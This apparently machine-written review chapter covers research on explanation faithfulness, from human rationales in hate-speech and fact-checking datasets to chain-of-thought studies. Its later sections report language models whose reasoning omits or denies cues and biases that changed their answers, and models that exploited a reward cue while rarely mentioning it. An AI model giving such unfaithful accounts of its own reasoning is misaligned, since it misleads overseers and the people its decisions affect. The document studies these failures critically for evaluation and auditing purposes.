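They describe this agreement as substantial or better. But each annotator's own marks count toward the majority, which raises the scores in the first three rows. The FEVER figure is based on 24 texts, and nobody measured agreement among the medical professionals.

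People agree less about hate speech. HateXplain's workers scored 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, for their labels, and all three workers chose different labels for 919 posts. Mathew and colleagues give no agreement figure for the highlights. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a model whose predictions differed from 597 of 1,922 HateXplain test labels. Two researchers reviewed these cases and judged 335 problematic, including posts labelled normal that contained derogatory language about a group. They reviewed only these cases, so their count doesn't give an error rate for the whole dataset. Their review suggests that some highlights support doubtful labels, and that some posts without highlights should have had them.

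### What overlap can reveal or hide

A low overlap score may mean that the model relies on something irrelevant, that the explanation is unfaithful, or that the annotators left good evidence unmarked. A high score is also ambiguous without separate evidence that the explanation is faithful.

The score also needs to be compared with chance. On CoS-E, DeYoung and colleagues found that scoring words at random gave an agreement of 0.594 with human marks, compared with 0.544 for LIME and 0.606 for attention. We can therefore learn little about the model from either method's result.

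Overlap scores can also miss a prejudice. Suppose a classifier labels the post "My Muslim neighbours make a killer curry" as offensive, and would do the same to almost any post containing "Muslim". A faithful rationale is "Muslim", which a reader will immediately see is a bad reason. An unfaithful rationale might be "killer", which looks like an innocent misunderstanding of slang. A developer who believed it might add more slang to the training data and leave the prejudice in place.

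An overlap score wouldn't help here, because annotators would label the post normal and HateXplain's procedure would then give it no human rationale to compare with. The comparison therefore leaves out harmless posts, even though wrongly flagging them is a main way such a prejudice hurts people.

If a hate speech classifier relies only on the word "Muslims", a faithful rationale for its prediction can still score well against human rationales when the post is hateful. For the post "Muslims disgust me", annotators might mark "disgust" and also "Muslims", since hate speech needs a target. The faithful rationale contains only "Muslims" and gets a token F1 of 0.67, because it has one of the two marked words and no others. A rationale that adds "disgust" gets a perfect 1, although that word had no effect on the prediction. An auditor who preferred the higher score would choose the less faithful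 rationale and could wrongly conclude that the model recognises expressions of hatred.

Results from real models also show that agreement with people is a poor guide to bias. Mathew and colleagues trained BERT and an older recurrent network with labels alone, then trained new versions to direct their attention to the highlighted words as well. One of their bias measures falls when a model confuses normal posts that mention a group with toxic posts that don't. In the table, higher is better in both columns of scores:

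| Network | Trained on | Attention's agreement with people (F1) | Avoiding false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Labels | 0.497 | 0.709 |
| BERT | Labels and highlights | 0.411 | 0.745 |
| Recurrent | Labels | 0.369 | 0.662 |
| Recurrent | Labels and highlights | 0.506 | 0.636 |

For each network, the version that agreed better with people did worse at avoiding false alarms. Two networks are too few to establish a general trade-off, and in both, two other bias measures improved with the highlights. But a developer who chose the version that agreed better with people would have ended up with more of this bias each time.

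### Whose reasons?

Using a single reference rationale also assumes that people have the same reasons. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, tested this with 744 annotators, split equally into six groups by ethnicity (Black, Latino or white) and age (under 36 or over 37). The texts were product and service reviews from DynaSent, film sentences from SST-2, and questions from CoS-E.

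One person from each group annotated each text. Annotators chose their own label before marking words, so nobody had to justify a label they disagreed with. The researchers compared rationales only for the 522 texts on which all six people had chosen the same label. Even on these texts, rationales differed between groups. Young Black annotators' rationales agreed least with those of the other groups on both kinds of review, while white annotators' rationales were on average closest to everyone else's.

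Jakobsen and colleagues next compared the human rationales with those of 16 fine-tuned models, including several versions of BERT. They extracted the models' rationales using attention and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output score backwards through the network and divides it among the words. With relevance propagation, the average token F1 was 0.29, and the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054 across models. On both kinds of review, the models matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except for white annotators on film sentences. CoS-E showed little difference between groups.

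A model that predicted a group's labels well didn't necessarily match that group's rationales. Larger models were generally more accurate, but their rationales mostly agreed less with people's, and the gaps between groups were no smaller. Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that a model can seem fair when judged by its accuracy while relying on reasons that only some groups share.

The evidence for differences between people is stronger than the evidence that the models' rationales, as they seem to, agree more with those of older people. People marked about 30 per cent of the words, and the researchers cut the machine rationales to match each group's average. Two random selections of 30 per cent would have an F1 of about 0.3, so the models' average of 0.29 is close to chance. The F1 expected by chance is also higher for a group that marks more words. In the study, older annotators marked more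 of the text than younger ones of the same ethnicity on both kinds of review, again except for white annotators on film sentences. The age pattern may therefore come largely from the length of the rationales.

Length doesn't explain the disagreement between people as easily, since young Black annotators marked slightly more text than average in the product and service reviews. But each group had only 48 people for those reviews and 26 for the film sentences. The researchers also replaced participants whose survey answers didn't match their recorded ethnicity. Many of them had registered as Latino and now described themselves as white. The results may not hold for people who identify with more than one group.

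This study didn't cover hate speech, where the choice of annotators could matter more. Mathew and colleagues note that African Americans use some words every day online that would be hateful coming from other people. An annotator who doesn't know this usage could highlight such a word as the reason a friendly post is offensive. Averaging three people's marks hides the disagreement, and a majority vote removes the minority's view.

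The people whose judgments serve as the reference can also be a narrow group by design. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that rationales written by language models sway how plausible people find an answer. Its raters all lived in the United States, spoke English as their main language and had a degree. The choice of people also matters for training. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes training models to match human rationales as a popular approach, which makes one set of people's reasons the model's target.

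### Expert rationales for media bias

In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) compared classifiers of biased news with rationales from trained annotators. They used 2,762 sentences from American news outlets, half of them biased. Five annotators had labelled each sentence and marked the biased wording, an average of 1.7 words per biased sentence. Despite their training, the annotators' agreement on the labels was low, with an alpha of 0.40.

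The researchers fine-tuned the smaller and larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They trained each one normally and again with attention supervision, which adds a penalty when the model's attention differs from the experts' marks:

loss = classification error + 0.5 × attention error

Each word has an expert mark of 1 or 0 and an attention weight in the last layer, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The attention error is the average squared difference between the two.

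To measure plausibility, they scored words in three ways: by last-layer attention, by attention combined across all layers, and by last-layer attention multiplied by its gradient. They calculated the AUROC, the probability that a word people marked scores higher than an unmarked one. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5 however many words people mark, so this measure avoids the problem with length.

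Agreement with the experts was moderate at best, ranging from 0.43 to 0.69. Attention supervision raised six of the twelve scores and lowered the rest. In both sizes of BERT, it lowered the agreement of last-layer attention, which it was meant to improve, much as in HateXplain. The researchers had chosen the weight of 0.5 because it improved agreement and classification for the smaller BERT on validation data, but both got worse on the test data.

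They also looked inside the models with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which parts affect the output. Here the parts were attention heads, the units that each compute one set of attention weights. The procedure had five steps:

1. Make a copy of each sentence with the expert-marked words masked.
2. Train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict bias from the network's final summary of the original sentence.
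3. Run the masked copy, restore one head's values from the original, and record how far the probe's prediction moves. Repeat this for every head and rank them.
4. Run the masked copies with only the top heads restored, and measure the gap between the average predictions for biased and unbiased sentences.
5. Run the original sentences with the same heads' values taken from the masked copies, and measure the gap again.

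Two scores summarise the results:

retention = gap with only the top heads restored / size of the full model's gap

rescue = gap with only the top heads restored − gap with the top heads replaced

High retention means that a few heads can recover most of the model's ability to separate biased from unbiased sentences. Positive rescue means that restoring those heads leaves a larger gap than replacing them does. The table gives the results for the top 30 heads, with the best of the three agreement scores for each model:

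| Model | Attention supervision | Classification F1 | Best agreement | Full gap | Retention | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | no | 0.829 | 0.583 | 0.306 | 0.57 | 0.091 |
| BERT, smaller | yes | 0.805 | 0.566 | 0.120 | 0.57 | 0.038 |
| BERT, larger | no | 0.812 | 0.621 | 0.016 | 0.92 | −0.001 |
| BERT, larger | yes | 0.809 | 0.535 | 0.063 | 0.41 | 0.006 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | no | 0.843 | 0.687 | 0.126 | 0.29 | 0.035 |
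| RoBERTa, smaller | yes | 0.831 | 0.674 | 0.087 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa, larger | no | 0.849 | 0.620 | 0.047 | 0.07 | 0.019 |
| RoBERTa, larger | yes | 0.863 | 0.661 | 0.071 | 0.03 | −0.035 |

Chen and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's agreement with experts and its retention, and models that agreed well with experts often had low retention. They conclude that plausibility and faithfulness aren't interchangeable and that researchers should evaluate them separately.

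That conclusion is sound, but this experiment supports it less than it seems to. Its "faithfulness" score measures whether a few heads can recover the prediction after the experts' words are removed. It doesn't test whether the model relied on the words an attribution method highlighted, so an attribution could be completely unfaithful without changing the score. The finding that attention matched people better while LIME did better on deletion tests addresses the question more directly.

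The highest retention, 0.92, is also misleading. The full gap for that model was only 0.016, and replacing the top heads barely changed it. Since the model classified sentences well, such a small gap may reflect a weak probe more than the model. Thirty heads are about a fifth of those in the smaller networks but less than a tenth of those in the larger ones, so the results are hard to compare across model sizes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that eight trained models are too few for strong conclusions about how the measures relate.

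### The case for plausibility

Plausibility still matters, because an explanation has to make sense to the person using it. A faithful list of 768 numbers per word would help neither an end user nor an auditor. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) argues that people should judge explanations directly, because explanations are meant to help them. A machine can also give a good reason that differs from the one an annotator marked, which an overlap score would count as a mistake.

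One study compared two versions of an older kind of network on film reviews. The first learned from human rationales which sentences to weight most heavily, and the second learned its weights from the labels alone. Crowd workers saw two copies of a review, each with one network's top three sentences highlighted, and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the predicted label. For 166 reviews that both networks had classified correctly, workers preferred the highlights from the network trained on human rationales 43 per cent of the time and those from the other network 20 per cent of the time, and judged the two equal in the remaining cases.

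One favourable review shows the reason for the preference. The network trained on rationales highlighted "the performances are absolutely breathtaking", while the other ranked a sentence about the limits of New York society in the film's plot highest. The first network was also slightly more accurate, at 90.0 per cent against 88.5 per cent. If two explanation methods are equally faithful, readability is a good reason to prefer one.

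The comparison left out wrong predictions, however. When Strout and colleagues looked at reviews that both networks had misclassified, the network trained on human rationales tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label. The other network highlighted more sentences that supported the correct label, which could have alerted a reader to the mistake. There were too few of these reviews for a firm conclusion, but they raise the possibility that training on human rationales makes a model's errors more convincing.

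## Explanations that language models write about themselves

Highlighted words show which parts of a text mattered, but not how the model connected them. In a fact-checking example from Sun, the highlighted words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". They don't show that the name in the claim matches the name in the evidence, which helps support the claim. A large language model can state that connection in a sentence. Researchers call a language model's explanation of its own answer a self-explanation. It requires neither gradients nor altered copies of the text, so anyone who can type a question can get one.

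### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. When a user asks for reasons after the model has answered, the answer is already part of that text, so the model writes a justification for a fixed conclusion.

The model can instead write its reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought. With M standing for the model, the process has two steps:

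reasoning = M(question)

answer = M(question, reasoning)

The reasoning can now help produce the answer, but so can anything in the question, because the model reads both. UNIREX has a similar limitation, since its predictor reads the full text as well as the rationale.

Developers train some recent models, known as reasoning models, to write long chains of thought before they answer. The user may see this reasoning, or only a short answer with a few reasons attached. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking a model for an explanation affects its accuracy, so the answer it explains may not be the one it would have given otherwise.

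### Why the text is plausible by default

Language models learn from text written by people, which includes many justifications, and developers then train them to give coherent and helpful replies. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that models tend to agree with their users (sycophancy), so an explanation is likely to fit what the reader already believes. A model can write such an explanation without any information about how it reached its answer.

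Plausibility also depends on the reader's knowledge. Technical terms in an explanation of a diagnosis may convince a layperson even when a doctor would reject the reasoning, so ratings from general annotators don't show whether experts would find an explanation plausible.

One model's reasoning can even lead other models to a wrong answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, took one model's reasoning, removed any explicit statement of its answer, and gave it to other models in place of their own reasoning. On medical calculations, this raised agreement between models from 25 per cent to as much as 66 per cent, and some of the shared answers were wrong. Fifteen researchers in computing or healthcare also rated the explanations. Their ratings followed this agreement more closely than they followed accuracy, although the comparison covered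 only four ways of producing the reasoning.

### Inserting a cue and looking for it in the explanation

The most common test of self-explanations uses a planted cue, but the experimenters put it in the question instead of the training data:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option C.
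3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer.
4. They check whether the explanation mentions the cue.

The result is the share of switched answers whose explanations mention the professor. An explanation that gives other reasons instead counts as unfaithful.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the cue-based design to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that cues such as an expert's suggested answer changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. By his account, Chen, Benton and colleagues then tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The explanations that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it,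 so brevity doesn't easily explain the omissions.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of cue. The cue changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models mentioned the cue ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, and a model's training and family predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by kind of cue. It was 53.9 per cent for cues that exploited sycophancy, and the lowest rate for any kind was 35.5 per cent.

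A keyword search found mentions of the cue in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the cue's influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that the answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. A keyword search can also count passing mentions. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the cue.

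These percentages depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For the sycophancy cues, two of the methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance (kappa of 0.06). The difference between 39 per cent in one study and 60 per cent in another may therefore come partly from differences in scoring.

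### Unmentioned influences in ordinary decisions

Real questions rarely include cues such as a note from a Stanford professor. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without added cues. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. Reasoning models did better than others but still weren't entirely faithful.

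Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for unmentioned influences on three kinds of decision: whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student. They call such an influence an unverbalized bias. "Bias" here means any systematic effect on decisions, whether or not it is unfair. Their automated method works as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decision, without seeing any decisions.
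2. For each attribute, it writes two versions of an application, one that makes the attribute prominent and one that removes or reduces it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes its reasoning.
4. Where the two decisions differ, another language model checks whether the reasoning cites the attribute. The method drops any attribute cited in more than 30 per cent of these cases.
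5. A statistical test compares the number of decisions that changed in each direction.

If a model approves 60 of 1,000 applications only when the attribute is prominent and 30 only when it isn't, the effect is (60 − 30) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points. Some changes in each direction could be random, so the test checks whether the imbalance is too large to be chance.

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning for the rejection, the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem. In its reasoning for the approval, the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation cited religion as a reason, and either would look like ordinary financial judgement to a loan officer who read it alone. Across 2,500 applications, those that mentioned a minority religion had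 an approval rate 3.7 percentage points higher, and the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

All seven models in the study were influenced by at least one factor that their explanations did not mention. These factors included gender, ethnicity, English proficiency, formal writing and, for one model, the ability to speak Spanish. To test their method, the researchers instructed a model to apply particular biases, either secretly or openly. The method detected 85 per cent of the secret biases and flagged none of the open ones.

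The individual findings are less certain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero for about a third of the detected effects. The paired applications might also differ in more than the intended attribute, although a quality check removed 42 per cent of the candidate attributes for problems like this.

The method also counts a denial as a mention. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's background and added that it was irrelevant to the loan. If the background still changed the decision, that explanation would be more misleading than one that omitted the background, but the method would discard the case. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes such denials in earlier work, where models wrote that they saw no hint in a question after an inserted hint had changed their answer.

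### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the cue test wrongly treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful. What an explanation says can be true even if it leaves out a cue. A network's computation is spread over many parts, so any short account of it in words has to omit something.

One study first ran the usual test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In every setting, at least 80 per cent of the explanations failed because they omitted the cue. The study then applied other tests to those explanations. When the reasoning was replaced with dots, the answer changed more than 20 per cent of the time in many settings, which suggests that those answers depended on the reasoning.

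To find out how much of a cue's influence passed through the reasoning, they separated two effects. With p as the probability of the suggested answer:

direct effect = p(question with cue, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, reasoning written with cue) − p(original question, original reasoning)

Suppose, for example, that the suggested answer starts with a probability of 0.10. If replacing the model's reasoning with the reasoning it wrote after seeing the cue raises that probability to 0.40, the indirect effect is 0.30, even though the question itself doesn't contain the cue. With the professor cue, the average indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, although the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

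The reasoning therefore helped produce the answer, which is good evidence against the view that chains of thought don't affect the answer. But it doesn't help a reader who wants to know why the answer changed, because it passed on the professor's influence without mentioning the professor. These explanations omit exactly the kind of factor that an auditor looking for prejudice needs to find.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the cue if it had more chances. They generated up to 128 explanations per question and estimated the probability that at least one of k explanations mentions it:

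faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of explanations whose answer switched, c is the number of those that mention the cue, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the professor cue, one model reached almost 0.9 with 16 explanations. They take the rise as a sign that the explanations are incomplete.

But faithful@k rises with k for any model that occasionally mentions the cue. If 2 of 20 explanations mention it, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@10 is 0.76. A user normally sees only one explanation, which would omit the cue nine times out of ten. Generating several explanations could still be an easy way to look for hidden influences, although it made little difference on the smaller models when the cues were hidden in metadata or visual marks.

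The language model that judged whether an explanation mentioned the cue was also unreliable. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. False reports could inflate faithful@k, because a single reported mention counts as a success. The tests that alter or remove the reasoning led to the same findings when repeated using only explanations that contained none of the cue's words.

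### Predicting what the model will do next

A useful explanation should let an observer predict how the model will treat similar cases, a property called simulatability. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured it in five steps:

1. A model answers a question, for instance whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a second case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.
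3. An observer sees the first case, the model's answer and the second case, and predicts the model's answer to the second.
4. The observer predicts again after reading the explanation.
5. The model answers the second case, and the researchers score both predictions.

The observers were five other language models. The scores are:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without)

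If an explanation raises the observers' accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, the gain is 10 percentage points. They were wrong 30 per cent of the time before, so the normalised gain is 10/30, or one third.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. On average, every model's explanations helped observers predict its answers, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the observers' wrong predictions. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always answer the same question in the same way. Even a perfect observer of Qwen3-32B would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8 per cent, compared with the 35.6 per cent measured.

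This is among the best evidence in favour of self-explanations, but the gain may not come from anything the model reveals about itself. An explanation also gives the observer general arguments about the case. To check this, the researchers swapped each self-explanation for one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains in per cent, averaged over the three best models in each family:

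| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

In every family, the models' own explanations were better than those of an outsider with no access to the model's workings. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but the advantage is small, since the outsider's explanations achieved roughly nine tenths of the gain.

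Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so its choice depended on sex despite the neutral principle in its explanation.

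### How both results can be true

Self-explanations can help observers predict a model's decisions and still regularly omit a cue that affected some of them. Prediction accuracy is measured across all cases, while a cue test covers only those the cue changed. For example, a hypothetical loan model usually refuses applicants whose debts exceed 40 per cent of their income, but decides 4 cases in 100 by religion. Its explanations mention only the debt rule. An observer who learns the rule might improve from 70 to 96 per cent accuracy, a normalised gain of 0.87, but every explanation would fail a cue test in the four cases that religion decided.

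The cue test covers only cases where the cue changed the answer, while simulatability is an average over all cases. They also involve different kinds of factor. Most of Mayne and colleagues' cases vary in features that anyone would expect to matter, such as chest pain or monthly salary, so a plausible explanation will include them. Explanations helped most with diabetes, where the normalised gain averaged 42.8 per cent, and least with moral dilemmas, where it was 6.0 per cent.

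Their results don't suggest that models generally hide social bias. When models predicted a person's income, changing the person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing race, sex or age did not. However, the study didn't search for unmentioned influences, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, and an effect of three or four percentage points could easily go unnoticed in its average.

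Mayne and colleagues also object that cue tests will stop working as models improve and are no longer misled by cues. This objection applies more to the professor's note than to a changed name or religion in a loan application, which still affected the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested. Neither test replaces experiments with people, who may read an explanation differently than a language model does.

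### Comparing named words with human marks and attribution scores

A model can also explain its answer by listing important words, which can be compared directly with highlighted rationales. In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked four language models to classify texts and, when a model was right, to list the words that supported its answer. They also scored the words in each text with layer-wise relevance propagation, then compared the words selected by each method with those that people had marked.

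The texts were film sentences in English, Danish and Italian, and English news articles that people had checked for signs of forced labour. With no word limit, the models named about 80 per cent of the words in a film sentence, while people had marked about 30 per cent. The researchers therefore told the models how many words people had marked and asked them to name no more than that.

Three of the models agreed moderately with people on English film sentences (kappa 0.53 to 0.60), while the fourth, Mixtral, agreed less (0.32 to 0.35). Agreement was mostly lower in Danish and Italian. On the news articles, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.44 depending on the model and the sign of forced labour. Agreement between the attribution scores and people was usually near zero.

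The words that the models named, the words with the highest attribution scores and the words that people marked did about equally well in a deletion test of faithfulness. The self-explanations were more plausible than the attributions but not clearly more or less faithful.

The human annotators had no knowledge of the models, yet the words they marked scored as well as the words the models chose. The test may therefore be measuring which words matter for the task, which a model can name without any insight into its own workings. The attribution scores were also at a disadvantage, because the highest-scoring words were often in the instructions rather than in the text to be classified. The researchers asked for reasons only when the model's answer was right, so the study can't show which words models name when they are wrong.

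### Training models to mention what influenced them

Ordinary training seems to do little to make explanations more faithful. In Young's account, Chen, Benton and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers only slightly increased how often models mentioned the cues they used, and the improvement then levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit a cue for reward mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

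Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded the explanations directly. One of their examples asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Suppose the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful, but switches to "to take credit" when the researchers insert the word "secretly". A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention "secretly". If the answer had stayed the same, the explanation should leave the word out. The reward is:

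reward = 1 if influence and mention match, otherwise 0

Influence means that the inserted text changed the answer, and mention means that the explanation refers to that text. During training, the model writes several explanations for each case, and the rewarded ones become more likely.

The researchers measured success by the correlation, over a whole dataset, between whether inserted text changed the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentioned that text. They balanced the data so that the text changed the answer in half the cases. A model that always or never mentions the text therefore scores zero. If the model is wrong equally often in both halves, a correlation of 0.6 means that it correctly mentions or omits the text in 80 per cent of cases.

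For inserted words like "secretly", training raised the correlation to 0.536 in Llama 3.1 and 0.404 in Qwen3, each with 8 billion parameters. The paper reports 0.664 and 0.607 for a second kind of insertion, a suggested answer from someone such as a teacher. But it reports the same two figures for a different task, in which models only had to say whether the suggestion had changed their answer. One pair may be a mistake, so the results for inserted words are safer to rely on.

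Models trained on that other task, answering yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer, became fairly good at it but still failed to mention the influence in their explanations. Models seem to need separate training to detect an influence and to disclose it.

The skill carried over to new sets of questions but only weakly to new kinds of insertion. Llama, trained on inserted words, reached 0.178 on suggested answers, or about 59 per cent of cases right under the same assumption. Qwen showed no such transfer, and neither model's skill transferred from suggested answers to inserted words. A company that trained a model to mention a teacher's opinion would therefore have little reason to expect it to mention an applicant's religion. Zaman and Srivastava warn against rewarding models for mentioning artificial cues for much the same reason.

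Training also made the explanations shorter. Shorter explanations are less likely to include a wrong mention but may leave out context that a reader needs. Cheah and colleagues measured influence only before training and didn't check how much the model's decisions changed afterwards, so the explanations might match what influenced the model before training but not after. They also didn't test whether people found the explanations plausible.

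### Judging explanations by whether people can act on them

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that existing tests can show whether self-explanations are faithful. A model may give different answers to the same question, and removing a comma can change its answer. It may also keep predicting a sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses sentiment, because it draws on what it learned in training. A test that alters the input can't easily separate these effects from unfaithfulness.

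They propose judging self-explanations also by their actionability, which means how far they help people to make informed decisions and take effective action. They suggest three uses:

- A language model could translate a technical explanation, such as a list of attribution scores, into plain words for people without training.
- It could present arguments for and against a decision and leave the choice to a person, as when a doctor reads the evidence for several diagnoses.
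- Different models could argue for different views, so that a group considers more possibilities before it decides.

Evaluators would then check whether people understood the explanation, made better decisions or considered a wider range of arguments. The proposal comes from an opinion paper with no experiments.

Faithfulness matters more for some of the three uses than for others. A doctor can check an argument for a diagnosis against the patient's notes, and a good argument remains good even if it played no part in the model's answer. A plain-language translation, however, is reliable only to the extent that it matches the technical explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that the language model may distort or invent causes, so they recommend verifying the text.

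They also want developers, regulators and affected people to use self-explanations to audit and contest automated decisions, but they concede that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and that actionability is no substitute for faithfulness. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant because of a sentence about religion, but its explanation is the applicant's debts. The applicant may then spend a year paying off a loan without improving the chance of approval.

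## Using explanations to find and reduce social bias

Storek and colleagues' first claim is that rationales uncover the bias a model has learned and help people reduce it. Few researchers had tested this when Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) reviewed the field in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*. They searched the main archive of language-processing papers for work that cited an explanation method and mentioned fairness or bias. Many papers gave fairness as a motive, but only a handful used explanations to look for bias, and nearly all of those explained just a few examples as a demonstration. Including work from outside the archive, the review lists seven studies, almost all about hate speech.

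Wang and colleagues have since tested the claim on a larger scale in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, the study that timed the attribution methods. They found that explanations can show which of a model's predictions are biased and can reduce several kinds of bias when developers use them in training, but explanations failed to show which of several models was fairest.

### Measuring reliance and unfairness

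The study used online comments from two collections labelled for toxicity, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. Each comment mentioned a race (black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). The researchers excluded comments that contained slurs for a group, because a slur can be a good reason for a toxic label. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the comments and prompted three larger models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion), to judge whether a comment was toxic. They explained the predictions with 16 variants of the common attribution methods, counting the average and the L2 norm of the same gradients as two variants.

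Words that name or indicate a social group are called sensitive tokens. A prediction's sensitive-token reliance is the attribution score of one of these words, the one whose score is largest when signs are ignored:

reliance = aⱼ, where j is the sensitive token with the largest |aⱼ|

Suppose a classifier labels the invented comment "The noisy Muslim family near the mosque" as toxic, with attribution scores of 0.45 for "noisy", 0.30 for "Muslim" and −0.12 for "mosque". The reliance is 0.30, the score for "Muslim". "Noisy" has a higher score but doesn't count because it doesn't indicate a group.

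Individual unfairness doesn't involve an explanation at all. The researcher swaps the words for one group with words for another, runs the model again, and compares the probabilities of the label it first predicted:

individual unfairness = |p(x) − average of p(x with the group swapped)|

Suppose the classifier gives the comment a 0.70 probability of being toxic. The probability falls to 0.40 when the comment uses "Christian" and "church" instead, and to 0.60 when it uses "Jewish" and "synagogue." These two average 0.50, so the individual unfairness is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20.

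The formula averages the probabilities for the swapped versions before comparing them with the original, so opposite changes can cancel out. If the two swaps had given 0.50 and 0.90, their average would have matched the original 0.70 and the unfairness would have been zero, although each swap changed the probability by 0.20. Here, this can happen only with religion, because race and gender have two groups each and so allow only one swap.

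The study also compared error rates between groups by adding up how far each group's rate was from the average. If a classifier misses 20 per cent of the toxic comments that mention one race and 10 per cent of those that mention the other, each rate is 5 points from the average of 15, so the disparity is 10 points.

Reducing individual unfairness can make the disparities between groups worse. Counterfactual data augmentation, a common remedy for bias, adds copies of the training comments with the group swapped. On comments about race from Civil Comments, it cut BERT's average individual unfairness from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but the disparity between groups rose from 10.04 to 18.45 points for missed toxic comments and from 0.50 to 5.88 for false alarms. A model can treat the words "black" and "white" alike and still make more mistakes on comments about one race, because comments about different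 races also differ in their other words.

### Flagging biased predictions within one model

To find out whether explanations flag biased predictions, Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between reliance and individual unfairness. They did this separately for each group and predicted label, then averaged the results without their signs, so even a useless method would score slightly above zero. The table gives some of the results for race on Civil Comments, with comprehensiveness in percentage points:

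| Method | BERT, comprehensiveness | BERT, correlation | Qwen3-4B, comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 16.08 | 0.40 | – | – |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | 0.62 | 20.05 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients, average | 10.68 | 0.45 | 14.21 | 0.04 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 4.82 | 0.50 | 12.30 | 0.32 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 0.62 | 10.34 | 0.14 |
| Occlusion, signs removed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 22.48 | 0.26 |
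| Gradient, average | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 | 0.06 |

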